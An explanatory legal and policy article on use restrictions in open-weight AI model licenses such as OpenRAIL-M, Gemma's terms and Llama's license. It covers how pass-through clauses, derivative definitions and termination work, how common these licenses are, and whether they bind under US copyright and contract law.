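# Use restrictions in AI model licenses: how they combine and whether they hold when models are fine-tuned, merged and distilled

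## What use restrictions in model licenses are, and how models are passed on

Many AI developers publish their models for anyone to download. Some attach a license with a *behavioral use clause*, which forbids certain uses, such as surveillance, harassment or disinformation. Because people copy, alter and republish models, these licenses usually add a *pass-through clause*, which requires anyone who passes a model on to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient.

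Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* let anyone use and modify the Gemma language models released before April 2026, except for the purposes on a list of prohibited uses. Suppose a developer trains one of these models further on Ukrainian legal texts and puts the result online. A hobbyist blends that model with another Gemma variant that is good at conversation, and puts the blend online too. A company downloads the blend and builds a chat assistant for tenants in disputes with their landlords. On paper, the developer has to pass Google's restrictions to the hobbyist, the hobbyist has to pass them to the company, and the company has to write them into the agreement under which tenants use the assistant. But the company has never dealt with Google, and may not know that the terms exist if the hobbyist forgot to include the license text.

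The model passed along this chain is a set of *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Downloading a model means copying its weights, and a model that anyone can download is *open-weight*. The Gemma model at the start is the *base model*. *Fine-tuning*, the developer's step, continues the training on a smaller set of new data and changes the weights somewhat. The developer could instead have left the base model unchanged and published an *adapter*, a small separate set of weights that changes the model's behavior when someone runs the two together. The best-known kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *Merging*, the hobbyist's step, combines the weights of two or more models into one by arithmetic, without further training. The simplest method is to average the corresponding weights. The company's *application* adds software around the model. Tenants send in text and get text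 back, and the weights stay on the company's server.

People also pass models on in ways this example leaves out. *Quantization* stores the weights at lower precision so that a large model fits on a smaller machine. Unsloth, which makes tools for fine-tuning, republished a Meta model in this form as *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* and kept Meta's license label on it. *Distillation* trains a second model on the outputs of the first until it behaves much like the first. This copies no weights, but Google's terms for the older Gemma models still count the second model as a derivative.

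A *license* is permission from the owner of a right to do something the owner could otherwise forbid, within stated limits. Programmers have used standard licenses for decades. A *permissive license*, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any use if the recipient keeps the notices. *Copyleft*, the rule in the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a derivative to release it under the same license and add no further restrictions. Like copyleft, a pass-through clause carries over to every copy, but it preserves fewer of the original terms. Someone who fine-tunes a model under one of the "open" licenses described below can keep the source code closed and choose new terms for the result, as long as those terms include the use restrictions.

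### Where the clauses came from

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, date the first proposal for such licenses to 2018. The RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses) initiative, a volunteer group, says it was founded in 2019. Its first licenses covered source code and finished software, not models.

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) made the full argument a few years later. It reviewed the options then open to a developer worried about misuse. There were many ethics guidelines (the paper cites a survey of 84), but nobody outside the companies enforced them, and legislation was slow. A developer could hold a model back, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it first published only a smaller version of its language model GPT-2, but that gave up most of the benefit of sharing. Software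 already routinely came with licenses, and some of them limited its use, for example to one company's internal work or to particular countries. Contractor and colleagues proposed using licenses to set ethical limits too. They acknowledged that the owner would have to find violations and be ready to go to court or arbitration.

BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research workshop, was the first large language model to make the idea widely known. RAIL helped write its license in 2022. Among other things, the license forbids using BLOOM to break the law, to spread verifiably false information or to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It covers the model and its derivatives, including fine-tuned and distilled ones, but the underlying source code keeps its existing open source terms. Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the same year, came with similar restrictions,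 and by January 2024 image generators were the most common kind of model under RAIL licenses. In 2023, Meta released Llama 2 under its own license, whose restrictions partly overlap with BLOOM's. The Falcon models came with a shorter list of restrictions. Google released Gemma with use restrictions in 2024.

McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen such a license for a prominent release. They commonly described wanting to release the work openly but worrying about what people would do with it. They had first looked at existing open source licenses and found them a poor fit. One, a roboticist, wanted terms against the destruction of people and property, which a license for text generators has little reason to include. Another said licensing was "not our expertise".

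As the licenses multiplied, RAIL proposed a naming scheme. A license counts as a RAIL if it restricts certain uses and requires at least the same restrictions in all downstream use and redistribution. Letters after the name show what the restrictions apply to: data (D), an application or service (A), a model (M) or source code (S), always in that order. A RAIL-MS, for example, restricts the use of a model and its source code. The prefix "Open", as in OpenRAIL-M, means that the licensor charges nothing and lets recipients relicense the work and its derivatives as they choose, as long as the use restrictions remain. ResearchRAIL, a later addition, limits use to research.

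Developers have not always followed the naming scheme. The AI Pubs OpenRAIL, a license for academic publications, allows only research use, which conflicts with the "Open" in its name. Google's terms for the older Gemma models meet both of RAIL's conditions but do not use the name. There is still some demand for the full range of RAIL licenses. RAIL's supporters put a license generator online in March 2024, with ten mandatory clauses and fifteen optional ones. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) counted 308 licenses from its first fourteen months. ResearchRAIL was the most popular type. More than half of the licenses covered models, and nearly half covered source code.

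Supporters of these clauses want to share a model widely without permitting uses they think are harmful, and a license lets them do this now, without waiting for legislation. Open source advocates object that software is free only if anyone may run it for any purpose, and that a model with a behavioral use clause is therefore not open source, whatever its license is called.

The objection rests on the Open Source Definition, the standard that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) applies to software licenses. The sixth of its ten points, reprinted in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavor. A permissive license is not enough to make an AI system open source, because the OSI's separate definition for AI systems also requires information about the training data. None of the sixteen notable open-weight releases that Mozilla examined included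 it. "Open-weight" is therefore the safer term for nearly everything discussed here.

### How common they are

Most models that people share sit on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload weights. McDuff and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million models there in 2025 and found a license on almost 650,000. RAIL-type licenses accounted for 12.1% and open source licenses for 61.5%. (These have to be shares of the licensed models, since 61.5% of 1.7 million would be more than all the models that had a license.)

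In the same group's earlier counts, RAIL licenses made up 1% of licensed models in September 2022, 10% in January 2023 and 24.0% in January 2024. By the 2025 paper's count, that share had halved to 12.1% in well under two years. The paper describes adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of models, since 12.1% of 650,000 is about 79,000, up from 41,700. The share may have fallen even more steeply, because the 2024 count kept Llama 2's license in a separate category, while the 2025 paper treats all licenses with behavioral use clauses as RAILs.

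A second count, by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They searched for *acceptable use policies*. The term usually means a list of forbidden uses in a document separate from the license, which the license may or may not incorporate, but they also counted restrictions written into the license itself, as in the RAILs. They found a policy or restriction of this kind for 106 models (21.2%). For most of these (17.8% of the sample), it was part of a custom license. Permissive licenses covered 61.4% of the sample.

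The difference between 21.2% and 12.1% doesn't show that restrictions are spreading or that popular models carry more of them. The larger study gives a fine-tune that nobody downloads the same weight as Llama, while the smaller one covers only the 500 top-ranked models. The denominators differ too. Chae and colleagues calculated their shares from all 500 models, including 75 with no explicit license. Among the 425 with one, 24.9% have a policy and 72.2% have a permissive license.

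The larger difficulty is deciding what counts as a restriction. Chae and colleagues included Gemma, which made up 3.4% of the sample, but left out Alibaba's model family, Qwen, which made up 19.2%. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the license nor the *model card* (the documentation page that accompanies a model) refers to it. Leaving Qwen out is defensible, because the case for a policy binding recipients who are unlikely to see it is weak. But including Qwen would have nearly doubled the share counted as restricted, from 21.2% to 40.4%.

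Even the near-identical figures for open licensing, 61.5% and 61.4%, match by coincidence, because the two studies group licenses differently. The larger study's open source category includes the copyleft GPL, and the smaller study's permissive category includes a few Creative Commons licenses and one of Nvidia's own. Both counts still support the rougher conclusion that most licensed models have no behavioral use clause in the license itself, and a substantial minority do.

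### The move towards permissive licenses

Both counts predate part of a shift away from use restrictions among the leading open-weight developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, is the clearest case. It released its V2 and V3 models under its own license agreement, which included a list of use restrictions, and put only the code under MIT. A contributor to the OSI forum thread *DeepSeek-R1* pointed out that R1, the reasoning model released in January 2025, was under MIT alone. A revised V3 followed in March 2025, also under MIT. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3-0324*, noticed the new license within hours of the upload, and according to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025), the company made no announcement. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, reports that the weights of a September 2026 model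 are also under MIT. Chae and colleagues' description of DeepSeek as using its own restricted license therefore fits only the older models.

Google made the same move in April 2026. In *Gemma 4* (2026), it presents the new models as the first in the family under Apache 2.0 and says the license gives developers clarity, letting them build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". That phrase fairly describes Google's own earlier terms. Gemma 4 is still the newest family on Google DeepMind's documentation site, *Google Gemma Open Models*. The Qwen models in the January 2026 sample were mostly under Apache 2.0, with a few under MIT. OpenAI also chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025.

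Meta has not joined them. The license for its Llama models includes an acceptable use policy, and its newer Muse line takes the same approach. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that in August 2026 chief executive Mark Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models, so that they could compete better with Chinese ones. Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a release under a new Muse Model License "with limited commercial terms".

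Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes those terms. Users must accept an acceptable use policy, and products must display the words "Built with Muse". A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate license. These terms all extend to derivatives and to the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether anyone can safely train another model on those outputs. Lambert, a longtime critic of such licenses, thinks they are a needless risk for a laboratory that is trying to win developers back, but notes that licenses have not so far determined which models people adopt.

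Of the terms on Lambert's list, only the acceptable use policy restricts what people may do with the model in the way a behavioral use clause does. The label and the revenue threshold protect Meta's commercial position, and Lambert notes that other prominent open-weight developers now set revenue thresholds too. The shift is therefore partial, since several large developers have dropped their lists of forbidden uses while commercial conditions have become more common at some others.

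When a developer adopts a new license for new models, its older models stay under the old one. Google's terms, in a version dated 1 April 2026, still govern the earlier Gemma models. By the time Gemma 4 came out, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma, and nearly all of them must descend from models under those terms.

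## How a license makes its restrictions follow the model

Any control Google has over the company at the end of the Gemma chain comes from the wording of the terms. The terms have to specify which later models the restrictions cover, what each person in the chain must pass on to the next, and what happens after a breach. Several developers took much of their wording from the OpenRAIL-M license, which BigScience (2022) adapted from BLOOM's license to suit any model.

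CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), dated four days later, covers Stable Diffusion. It has the same clauses but drops two of the thirteen forbidden uses. DeepSeek (2023) began the license for its older models with a lightly edited version of CompVis' preamble. DeepSeek's forbidden uses include military use, according to Chae and colleagues, and DeepSeek can restrict use that breaks the terms. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, describes a pass-through duty in section 4(a) of DeepSeek's license, the same section as in OpenRAIL-M.

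Google also reused parts of OpenRAIL-M in its terms for the older Gemma models, but put the forbidden uses in a separate document, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. Meta wrote its own text for Llama. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) covers the newest Llama models, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* lists the forbidden uses. Google and Meta both *incorporate* their policies *by reference*, which means a sentence in the license makes the policy part of the agreement.

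| | OpenRAIL-M (BigScience, CompVis) | Older Gemma terms (Google) | Llama 4 license (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the forbidden uses | Attachment to the license | Policy on Google's website | Policy on Meta's website |
| Must redistributors put the restrictions in their own terms? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What must go with a copy of the weights | The license and a notice of the restrictions | The terms, a notice of the restrictions and a "Notice" file | The license, a "Notice" file and the words "Built with Llama" |
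| Is a model trained on outputs a derivative? | Yes, if the aim is similar performance | Yes, if the aim is similar performance | No definition, but its name must begin with "Llama" |
| Termination for misuse | No clause | Yes | Yes |
| Right to restrict use remotely | Yes | Yes | No clause |
| Changes to the list | No clause | Google may update it | The policy points to "the most recent copy" online |

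### Passing the restrictions on

Under paragraph 4(a) of OpenRAIL-M, anyone who distributes the model or a derivative must include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs the next person's use, and must tell that person that the restrictions apply. Google's terms set the same condition in nearly the same words. Both texts count online access as distribution, even though no weights leave the server, so the company with the assistant for tenants needs the restrictions in its terms of service.

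Meta's license has no pass-through clause of this kind. A redistributor has to include a copy of Meta's agreement, and anyone who then uses any part of the Llama materials nominally agrees to it. Meta therefore relies on a direct agreement with each recipient. Its policy also forbids users to "allow others to use" the model for the listed purposes, which makes a company responsible for how its customers use the model, even if they never receive the weights.

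Google's terms combine the two methods, since they also bind anyone who uses Gemma. The difference between the methods may be small in practice, because a hobbyist who forgets to include the license file is unlikely to have written the restrictions into their own terms.

OpenRAIL-M sets only minimum terms for later licenses, whereas copyleft fixes all of them. Each person who passes on the model may add restrictions but may not remove any. BigScience says in its FAQ that the only condition on choosing a new license is that it include the restrictions, although OpenRAIL-M also requires redistributors to pass on a copy of the original license and keep its copyright notices.

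The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* is a separate license that includes a section of prohibited uses so that people can apply it to derivatives of Stable Diffusion. The project recommends it only for those derivatives, because that section stops it from being a free software license.

BigCode, a research project that builds code-writing models, later loosened the minimum in its *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, which lets a redistributor replace the restrictions with "similar" ones that accomplish the same purpose. After a few replacements, the list could look quite different from BigCode's.

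### Who is supposed to enforce them

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell objected that the pass-through clause leaves enforcement vague. The clause requires a redistributor to make the restrictions enforceable, but it does not specify who can enforce them, and making a term enforceable is different from enforcing it. Suppose BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass Mitchell online. Mitchell could not tell from the license whether he, BigScience or only the company could sue the harasser. He also could not tell whether the company would have to act, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing.

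Mitchell found a similar problem in paragraph 5, under which redistributors must "require" their users "to comply" with the restrictions. The paragraph lacks the word "agree", which lawyers associate with a contract. "Require" could mean anything from putting a sentence in the terms of service to taking violators to court. Mitchell wondered whether the drafters mainly wanted to express concern. A stronger license would make downstream developers enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations up the chain, and would let people harmed by misuse enforce the terms themselves.

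BigScience had answered part of this before Mitchell wrote. In its FAQ, it leaves enforcement to the discretion of whoever adopts the license for a model, and argues that the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody is enforcing them. The original licensor therefore does not have to act, but the FAQ is only a commentary on the license, and it does not settle what the company in the middle has to do. Mitchell agrees that a credible legal threat can deter people, but a threat is less credible if it is unclear who could carry it out.

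BigCode's later version fixes some of the drafting. It makes compliance a condition of the permissions, puts "You agree" in the main clause on use, and describes the document as a contract between the licensor and "You". BigCode defines "You" to include anyone who uses the model, so the licensor has a clearer argument for acting directly against the harasser. BigScience used much the same definition but never called its license a contract so plainly. BigCode's version leaves out Mitchell's larger proposals, so downstream developers have no duty to enforce anything and victims get no rights.

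### What counts as a derivative

The restrictions follow only models that the license treats as derived from the original. Copyright law has its own concept of a derivative work, but a license can define the term more widely. Anything that meets the license's definition is a *contractual derivative*.

OpenRAIL-M's definition of a derivative covers modifications of the model, works based on it, and any other model created by transferring "patterns of the weights, parameters, activations or output" so that the new model performs similarly to the original. It lists distillation and training on synthetic data as examples. Google's definition is nearly identical but adds that outputs are not themselves derivatives.

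The requirement of similar performance limits which models Gemma's terms cover. Suppose a shop has a Gemma model sort customer complaints by topic, then trains a small classifier on the results. Because the classifier does one narrow task, the shop could argue that it was never meant to perform like Gemma. BigCode's license has no such requirement and covers any model created by such a transfer, whatever the purpose, so a classifier made the same way from a BigCode model is much more likely to be covered.

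BigCode has also treated applications as derivatives. The FAQ for an interim version, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, describes a company that fine-tunes a model and builds a coding assistant on it. According to the FAQ, the assistant is a derivative, and its terms of service must include the restrictions. Version 1 no longer mentions "works based on the Model", the phrase that best supported this reading. The company would still have to include the restrictions, because offering the assistant online would count as sharing the model.

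Meta's license refers to "derivative works" without defining them, so the phrase probably has its copyright meaning. A fine-tune contains Meta's weights in altered form and fits that meaning fairly well, but a model that has only been trained on Llama's outputs may not. Meta separately requires anyone who distributes an output-trained model to put "Llama" at the start of its name. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using outputs to train any other model, and Meta changed this with Llama 3.1.

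The licenses also cover outputs that are not used for training. BigScience and Google claim no rights in what a user generates. OpenRAIL-M adds that no use of an output may violate the license. If someone generates a fake news story as a joke and later posts it to ruin a competitor, the breach may occur only when they post it, after the model is no longer involved. Google's terms make users responsible for what they do with outputs but have no equivalent general rule. Meta's policy forbids users from passing off Llama's outputs as human work.

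### Ending the permission or changing its terms

OpenRAIL-M grants an "irrevocable" copyright license and has no clause that ends it after misuse. The patent license ends only if the recipient brings a patent suit over the model. The copyright grant is still "subject to the terms and conditions" of the license, so a licensor could argue that it never permitted the forbidden use, though a court might not agree. BigCode deleted the word "irrevocable" from its version of the license.

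Google and Meta can both terminate a user's license after any breach. Google's terms then require the user to delete Gemma and every derivative under their control, which as written includes a separate model distilled from Gemma. Meta's license requires deletion of the "Llama Materials", which it defines as Meta's own models and documentation or any portion of them. A fine-tuned model would probably count as containing a portion, but a distilled model might not. Neither document specifies what happens to people who got their copies from a user whose license was terminated.

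Google and BigScience also reserve the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". BigScience further reserves the right to update the model electronically and modify its outputs, and asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. A licensor has no obvious technical way to do these things to weights on someone else's disk. BigCode acknowledges in its FAQ that its models have no built-in mechanism for remote restriction. It could block a user by revoking their access key, but only where the model runs behind an API (a connection through which other programs send requests). BigCode also dropped the duty to use the latest version.

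A list of forbidden uses inside the license stays as it was on the day of the download, while an online policy can change. Google reserves the right to update its policy "from time to time", but neither its documents nor Meta's make clear whether someone who downloaded the weights earlier must follow a newer version. Meta's licenses also link to policies on different sites. The Llama 4 license that the software company Wind River distributes gives an address on Meta's Llama website, while Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* now links to the company's developer site.

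A separate policy can also hold terms that readers would expect in the license. Meta's license grants "worldwide" rights to Llama 4, but the policy withholds rights to any multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text, for example) from people domiciled in the European Union and companies based there. Only end users of a finished product are exempt. A German start-up that read only the license would think it had permission.

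### The same subject in different words

In a 2024 paper, McDuff and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 types. Almost all the licenses had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, while only some covered health care or military use. Even clauses on the same subject can be worded very differently.

| | OpenRAIL-M | Llama 4 policy | Gemma policy |
|---|---|---|---|
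| Harassment | "To defame, disparage or otherwise harass others" | "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying of individuals or groups" | Harassment or bullying "to intimidate, abuse, or insult others" |
| Medical advice | "To provide medical advice and medical results interpretation" | "unauthorized or unlicensed practice" of medicine and other professions | "illegal or unlicensed practice" of medicine and other professions |
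| Military use | No clause | "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | No clause |

In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues measured how similar the lists are by counting shared two-word sequences. Almost all the lists had some overlap, a few were nearly identical, and most shared at least 10% of their sequences with at least one other list. The researchers take this as a sign that the licenses are converging, and give the harassment clauses as an example.

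Shared word pairs are a poor guide to what a license forbids, though. BigCode changed BigScience's harassment clause to "To intentionally defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". This keeps five of the original six word pairs, but the clause now covers only intentional acts. BigScience's and Meta's harassment clauses have no word pair in common, yet both would cover a campaign of threatening messages. They differ on milder cases. A scathing film review disparages the director, so a critic who drafts one with a model under OpenRAIL-M is arguably in breach, while Meta's wording would not obviously cover it.

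The medical clauses differ more. OpenRAIL-M forbids a licensed clinic from using a model to explain blood test results to its patients, however well qualified the staff are. Meta and Google prohibit only unlicensed practice, so their clauses don't cover the clinic. BigCode forbids medical advice only if the user intends it as a substitute for professional advice. Google's clause also covers law, so the company with the assistant for tenants has to consider whether explaining a lease counts as practicing law without a license.

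Meta's clause on military use comes under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm, so it is debatable whether payroll software for an army would break it. BigScience's license has no military clause, but it forbids generating information for use in law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. Meta's policy has no general equivalent of that restriction.

Some clauses have changed quickly. BLOOM's license forbade generating text "in any context" without disclosing that a machine wrote it. When a BigScience member posting as yjernite invited comments on Hugging Face, in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, one researcher replied that the clause affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text. CompVis left the clause out, and BigCode limited it to public contexts. BigScience suggests asking the licensor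 for an exception when a forbidden use seems harmless, and Meta also considers requests case by case.

### A permissive license with a separate policy

Some developers leave forbidden uses out of the license and publish them in a separate policy. Alibaba does this with Qwen, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 with a usage policy. According to McDuff and colleagues, Microsoft releases its Phi models under an open source license with milder guidance that asks users to obey the law and take care in high-risk settings. Google's terms for the older Gemma models make the policy part of the agreement, although Chae and colleagues list these models among those with a separate policy. Apache 2.0 has no clause that makes a usage policy part of the license.

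Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves "no doctrinal room" for limits on use. By their account, section 2 grants broad and unconditional rights, section 4 lists all the conditions on redistribution, and section 9 does not require anyone to accept the license. A use policy therefore conflicts with the license, and the license will often override it. They also cite the Open Source Definition's rule against discriminating between fields of endeavor. But that rule only determines whether a license qualifies as open source, so a restriction that breaks it may still be binding.

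The point about section 9 is a mistake. That section lets redistributors offer support or a warranty at their own risk, and does not cover acceptance of the license. This is clear from the text of the section, which Chae and colleagues reprint in an appendix. They may have been thinking of section 9 of GPL version 3, which does cover acceptance.

The grant in section 2 is also conditional, because it is "subject to the terms and conditions of this License". That wording supports their case, because Apache 2.0 defines "License" as the terms in sections 1 to 9 of the document, which do not include a policy on a company's website.

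Section 4 of Apache 2.0 lets someone who downloads a Qwen model under that license pass it on as long as they include the license and the required notices. They don't have to mention Alibaba's policy, so the next recipient may never hear of it. Section 4 also lets anyone who modifies the work put additional or different terms on their own version. A company that fine-tunes Qwen could therefore publish the result with a list of forbidden uses, but the license doesn't require it to.

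Paragraph 4 of OpenRAIL-M repeats almost word for word Apache 2.0's sentence permitting additional or different terms, but adds a requirement to keep the use restrictions. In the earlier BLOOM license, BigScience (2022) explained that, to promote responsible use, it had departed from the Apache 2.0 terms that covered the project's other resources.

Apache 2.0 doesn't prevent a developer from making a separate agreement. If Alibaba required people to accept its usage policy before downloading Qwen, they might have to keep that promise despite their rights under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues accept that a policy can bind people who consent to it. But anyone who then got the weights from one of those people would not have agreed to the policy. A separate policy published alongside a permissive license can therefore bind, at best, those who get the model directly from the developer, because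 the license doesn't require them to pass the policy on.

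## Whether the restrictions bind: copyright, contract and the recipient who never agreed

If the company at the end of the Gemma chain used its model for something on Google's list, Google could try to stop it through copyright or through contract. Anyone who copies a protected work without permission infringes copyright, even if they have never heard of the owner, but this helps Google only if what was copied is protected. A contract can cover things that nobody owns, but it binds only the people who agreed to it. A pass-through clause requires anyone who passes the model on to get that agreement from the next recipient. If someone in the chain leaves the clause out, Google would probably have only copyright to use against later recipients.

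### Whether anyone owns the weights

American copyright law gives a copyright owner exclusive rights, including the rights to copy a work, make derivative works from it and distribute copies. A license for weights is permission to do these things. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, nobody needs a license to do them.

That is probably the position for most models, according to Henderson and Lemley (2025) in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. Their main argument is about authorship. The US Copyright Office's 2023 guidance on works containing AI-generated material requires that a human exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its traditional elements, and it compares writing a prompt to instructing a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley apply the same comparison to training. A developer chooses the data and the method, but a largely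 automated and partly random process sets the model's billions of weights, and nobody chooses their individual values.

They also argue that weights are functional. The Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, and weights are numbers that turn an input into an output. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, makes the same argument and traces it to *Baker v. Selden*, in which the Supreme Court held in 1879 that copyright in a book about a bookkeeping system did not cover the system.

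The argument from function is weak by itself, because ordinary programs are functional too and copying a whole program is still infringement. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), an appeals court protected object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs, even though people cannot easily read it. The cases that refused protection to functional elements generally involved someone who copied part of a program, such as its interface, and wrote the rest from scratch. Someone who downloads a model copies all of its weights. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge this difference, and their answer makes the case against copyright depend on authorship again. They argue that object code is mostly a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights do not translate anything a person wrote.

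Developers filter data, write sample answers, run several versions of the training and keep the model whose behavior they like. The best precedent for treating these choices as authorship may be *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), which the Copyright Office cites for the rule that an author is a human being. The Supreme Court protected a photograph of Oscar Wilde, although a camera had made the image, because the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and the light. A developer could claim to have arranged the training in a similar way. The comparison is imperfect because a photographer can see roughly how the arrangement will look in the picture, while a developer cannot foresee the weights and has no preference among sets of numbers that behave alike. Henderson and Lemley add that researchers can now edit some of a model's behaviors precisely, but that automated training still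 produces most of them.

A developer might instead claim copyright in its training data as a compilation, since American law protects an original selection of data. Henderson and Lemley doubt that taking everything a scraper can reach is original enough, though deliberate filtering might be. Even then, the copyright would cover the dataset, and a model would rarely be similar enough to it to count as a derivative work. AI companies also have a reason not to argue otherwise, since doing so would concede much of the theory on which writers and publishers are suing them, that models contain copies of their works.

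The software that accompanies a model may well be protected by copyright. But it is usually a small amount of code, and people can load the same weights with other software.

All of this is a prediction, because Henderson and Lemley rely on guidance about outputs rather than a ruling about weights. McCabe also cites *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), where a federal judge held that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use. The case gives less support than McCabe suggests, because whether Anthropic could train on the books is a separate question from whether it owns the resulting weights.

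The result might differ under European law, although Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have similar doubts about weights under EU and Canadian law. EU law protects a computer program only if it is its author's own intellectual creation, so German and French courts would also have to ask about human choices. The EU also has a database right, which the United States lacks. That right rewards investment, so the absence of a human author would matter less. But it covers collections of items that people can retrieve one by one, and a single weight means nothing by itself, so the right fits a training dataset much better than a model.

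### Which broken terms count as infringement

Even if a court decides that copyright protects model weights, a licensor who sues for infringement must still show that the broken term was a *condition*, meaning that it limited the copyright permission. Breaking a *covenant*, a promise that doesn't limit that permission, is only a breach of contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* is the leading case on conditions in open source licenses. Jacobsen wrote software for controlling model trains and gave it away under the Artistic License, which allowed people to copy, modify and distribute it if they met certain terms. Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer* notes that Katzer put the code into commercial software. Katzer did not describe the changes to the files or include the licensing information, according to Berquist's *Breach of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses* (2008).

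The trial court thought that Katzer had at most breached a contract, and it refused to order Katzer to stop because a breach of contract creates no presumption of irreparable harm. The Federal Circuit (2008), an appeals court that mostly hears patent cases, took the appeal because the lawsuit also involved patents. It held that the terms were conditions and that Katzer had acted outside the license. Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein's *Copying Of Open Source Software In Violation Of Artistic Licence* explains that Jacobsen would have had no copyright claim if the terms had been covenants.

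The terms Katzer broke covered what must accompany a copy when someone passes it on. A pass-through clause covers much the same thing, and OpenRAIL-M uses the same wording, permitting distribution "provided that" the distributor includes the restrictions. *Jacobsen* is therefore a good precedent for enforcing the pass-through clause under copyright law, if there is a copyright.

It is a weaker precedent for the restrictions themselves. *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (Callahan, 2010) concerned Glider, a program sold by MDY that automatically played the early levels of the online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard's terms of use prohibited such bots. If the prohibition was a condition of the license, players who ran Glider were infringing copyright, and MDY was liable for their infringement.

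The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that World of Warcraft's ban on bots was a covenant. Under the court's test, quoted in Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011), a licensee infringes only by exceeding the license in a way that involves one of the owner's exclusive rights. Glider, the bot in the case, did not copy or alter the game. Mondaq's *Appeals Court World of Warcraft Bots Do Not Infringe* contrasts a ban on distributing copies, which could be a condition, with a ban on harassing other players, which is a covenant. The harassment clauses in model licenses are much like the ban on harassing players.

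A ban on surveillance looks like a covenant for the same reason. Suppose a security firm downloads a model under a license with such a ban, uses it to caption photographs, and later connects it to a street camera to follow individual people. Following people does not copy, adapt or distribute the weights. The licensor could reply that running the model copies the weights into the computer's memory, and that the license never allowed copying for this purpose.

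The Ninth Circuit had considered that reply. In a passage quoted in *MDY v. BLIZZARD*, a post to a free software mailing list (Terekhov, 2010), the court warned that software owners could otherwise turn "any disfavored conduct during software use" into infringement, because a running program is always copying itself into memory. BigCode's license makes compliance a condition of its permissions, but this would not help much, because the court was worried about owners "purporting to condition" a license on good behavior.

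The licensor has a better case against a firm that fine-tunes the model on photographs of faces and sells copies to police departments. Adapting and distributing the model are exclusive rights of the copyright holder, and the license did not permit either for surveillance. A court could still decide that the licensor's real objection was to the surveillance and that the copying was incidental. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit could also reject the test in *MDY*, which does not bind them.

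### When a downloader has agreed

A covenant is still enforceable as a contract if one was formed. American courts generally accept a click as agreement. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Ninth Circuit enforces *clickwrap*, where the user has to click to accept a website's terms, but not *browsewrap*, where the terms are somewhere on the site and the user never has to accept them. A notice beside the sign-in button saying that using the service means accepting the terms is somewhere in between.

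Newman and Sawicki (2026) note in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that courts treat online terms as contracts even though few people read them. All 86 generative AI tools in their sample had terms attached. In an earlier study they cite, only 0.2% of internet users opened the terms they were offered.

Meta and Stability AI both use clickwrap on the official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion. A model page that shows a license label but lets anyone download the files without clicking to accept the terms is closer to browsewrap, as is a copy that somebody has uploaded elsewhere. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload models with the license terms changed or missing.

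Clicking to accept a license may also fail to bind the user to terms that are hard to find. Hansen, Xu and Samberg's *Contractual Override* describes a 2010 Colorado decision about a clause that was reachable only through several layers of navigation and was not clearly part of the agreement. A license that lists its forbidden uses on a separate website runs some of this risk, though a single working link is much easier to follow.

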